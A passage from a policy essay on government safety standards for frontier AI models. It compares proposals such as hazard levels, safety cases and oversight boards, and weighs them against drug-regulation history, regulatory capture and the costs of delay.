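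The paper bases its proposal on the US government's categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Officials can place a nuclear facility in a category largely by measuring how much radioactive material it holds. A laboratory can usually look up the recommended precautions for a known virus. To categorize an AI model, testers would first have to measure how much it could help an attacker, and they might reasonably disagree. The paper proposes that the agencies check their levels against real incidents, but there has been no AI-assisted pandemic to check them against.

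Even so, rough official levels could be an improvement. If the government set the levels, Calder could not move its model to a lower one just before a launch. With a six-month deadline, the agencies would probably start from the companies' existing thresholds, but every developer would then have the same ones.

| Proposal | What the standard would cover | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
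| *Certified Safe* | The model and the company's security | The actual list of requirements |
| Safety cases | The model in a stated use | An agreed limit and enough skilled reviewers |
| FINRA-style body | The model | A settled science of testing |
| Accounting-style board | Mainly the company's controls | A limit on the model's danger |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model's hacking abilities | Power to refuse a release |
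| White House accord | The company's controls | A limit on the model's danger |
| Hazard levels | The model and the company's safeguards | A reliable way to assign a level |

Some members of Congress want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing this power, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell called for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

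If officials could block models without applying a published standard, their decisions would be open to the political pressure that Gadinis fears. An official could block a rival's model or approve a friend's, and outsiders would struggle to prove the decision wrong. A published test, even a crude one, would make such favouritism easier to challenge in court.

### Poor standards, capture and delay

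An early standard might measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can miss important dangers while giving the impression that a model is safe. Whether a poor test does harm depends largely on what it replaces. Suppose that developers' own checks catch half of all dangerous models, and a new official test catches only 40 per cent. If the developers keep their own checks, and the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the share of dangerous models that gets through both is:

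0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The official test cuts the share that gets through from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. But if developers drop their own checks and rely on the official test, 60 per cent get through, which is worse than having no official test. A regulator that introduces a weak test should therefore make clear that passing it is not enough.

Drug regulation began with a fairly crude law. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law gave the FDA only 60 days to object and did not require evidence that the drug worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, still used the law to keep thalidomide off the US market before the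 drug's link to birth defects was widely known. Congress strengthened the law in 1962.

This is a good argument for letting a regulator refuse approval before every standard is ready. It is weaker support for expecting the regulator to catch subtle dangers in AI models, because toxicologists in 1937 already knew how to test for poison and the company had not asked them to.

OpenAI argues for a gradual approach in which governments adopt safeguards that people already agree on and strengthen them as they learn more. This is sensible and fits the history of drug regulation, but companies are most likely to agree on safeguards they already use. OpenAI also has an interest in rules it can easily meet, and the companies that helped write the first version would be well placed to resist a stricter one.

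A regulator can favour industry without being corrupt, especially if it depends on companies for staff, data and test methods. Gadinis writes approvingly that the EU's AI Act copied much of the structure companies had already built. This saves time and produces rules that companies can follow, but it also writes any weakness the companies share into law. Separate funding for standard-setters would help, as would a few experts with no plans to return to the industry. Taxpayer funding would not prevent political control, which is a different danger.

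Waiting also has drawbacks. The aviation committee on machine learning has spent seven years on a standard for small, single-purpose networks. If AI regulators took as long, developers would release many generations of models under limits they set themselves. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed definitions of acceptable risk, independent verification and a power to stop among the gaps to fill.

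Slow approval of individual models would be a separate problem. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, so an agency can get faster with experience. But an AI model that waited 11 months would probably be out of date before anyone could use it, and patients might miss out on treatments it could have helped find. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the tests while the model trains.

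A government could also make each standard expire, perhaps 12 months after publication. Officials would then have to defend or replace a poor test, and companies would know that passing this year's version did not guarantee approval next year. But if an understaffed agency missed the date, developers could again be left with only their own thresholds.
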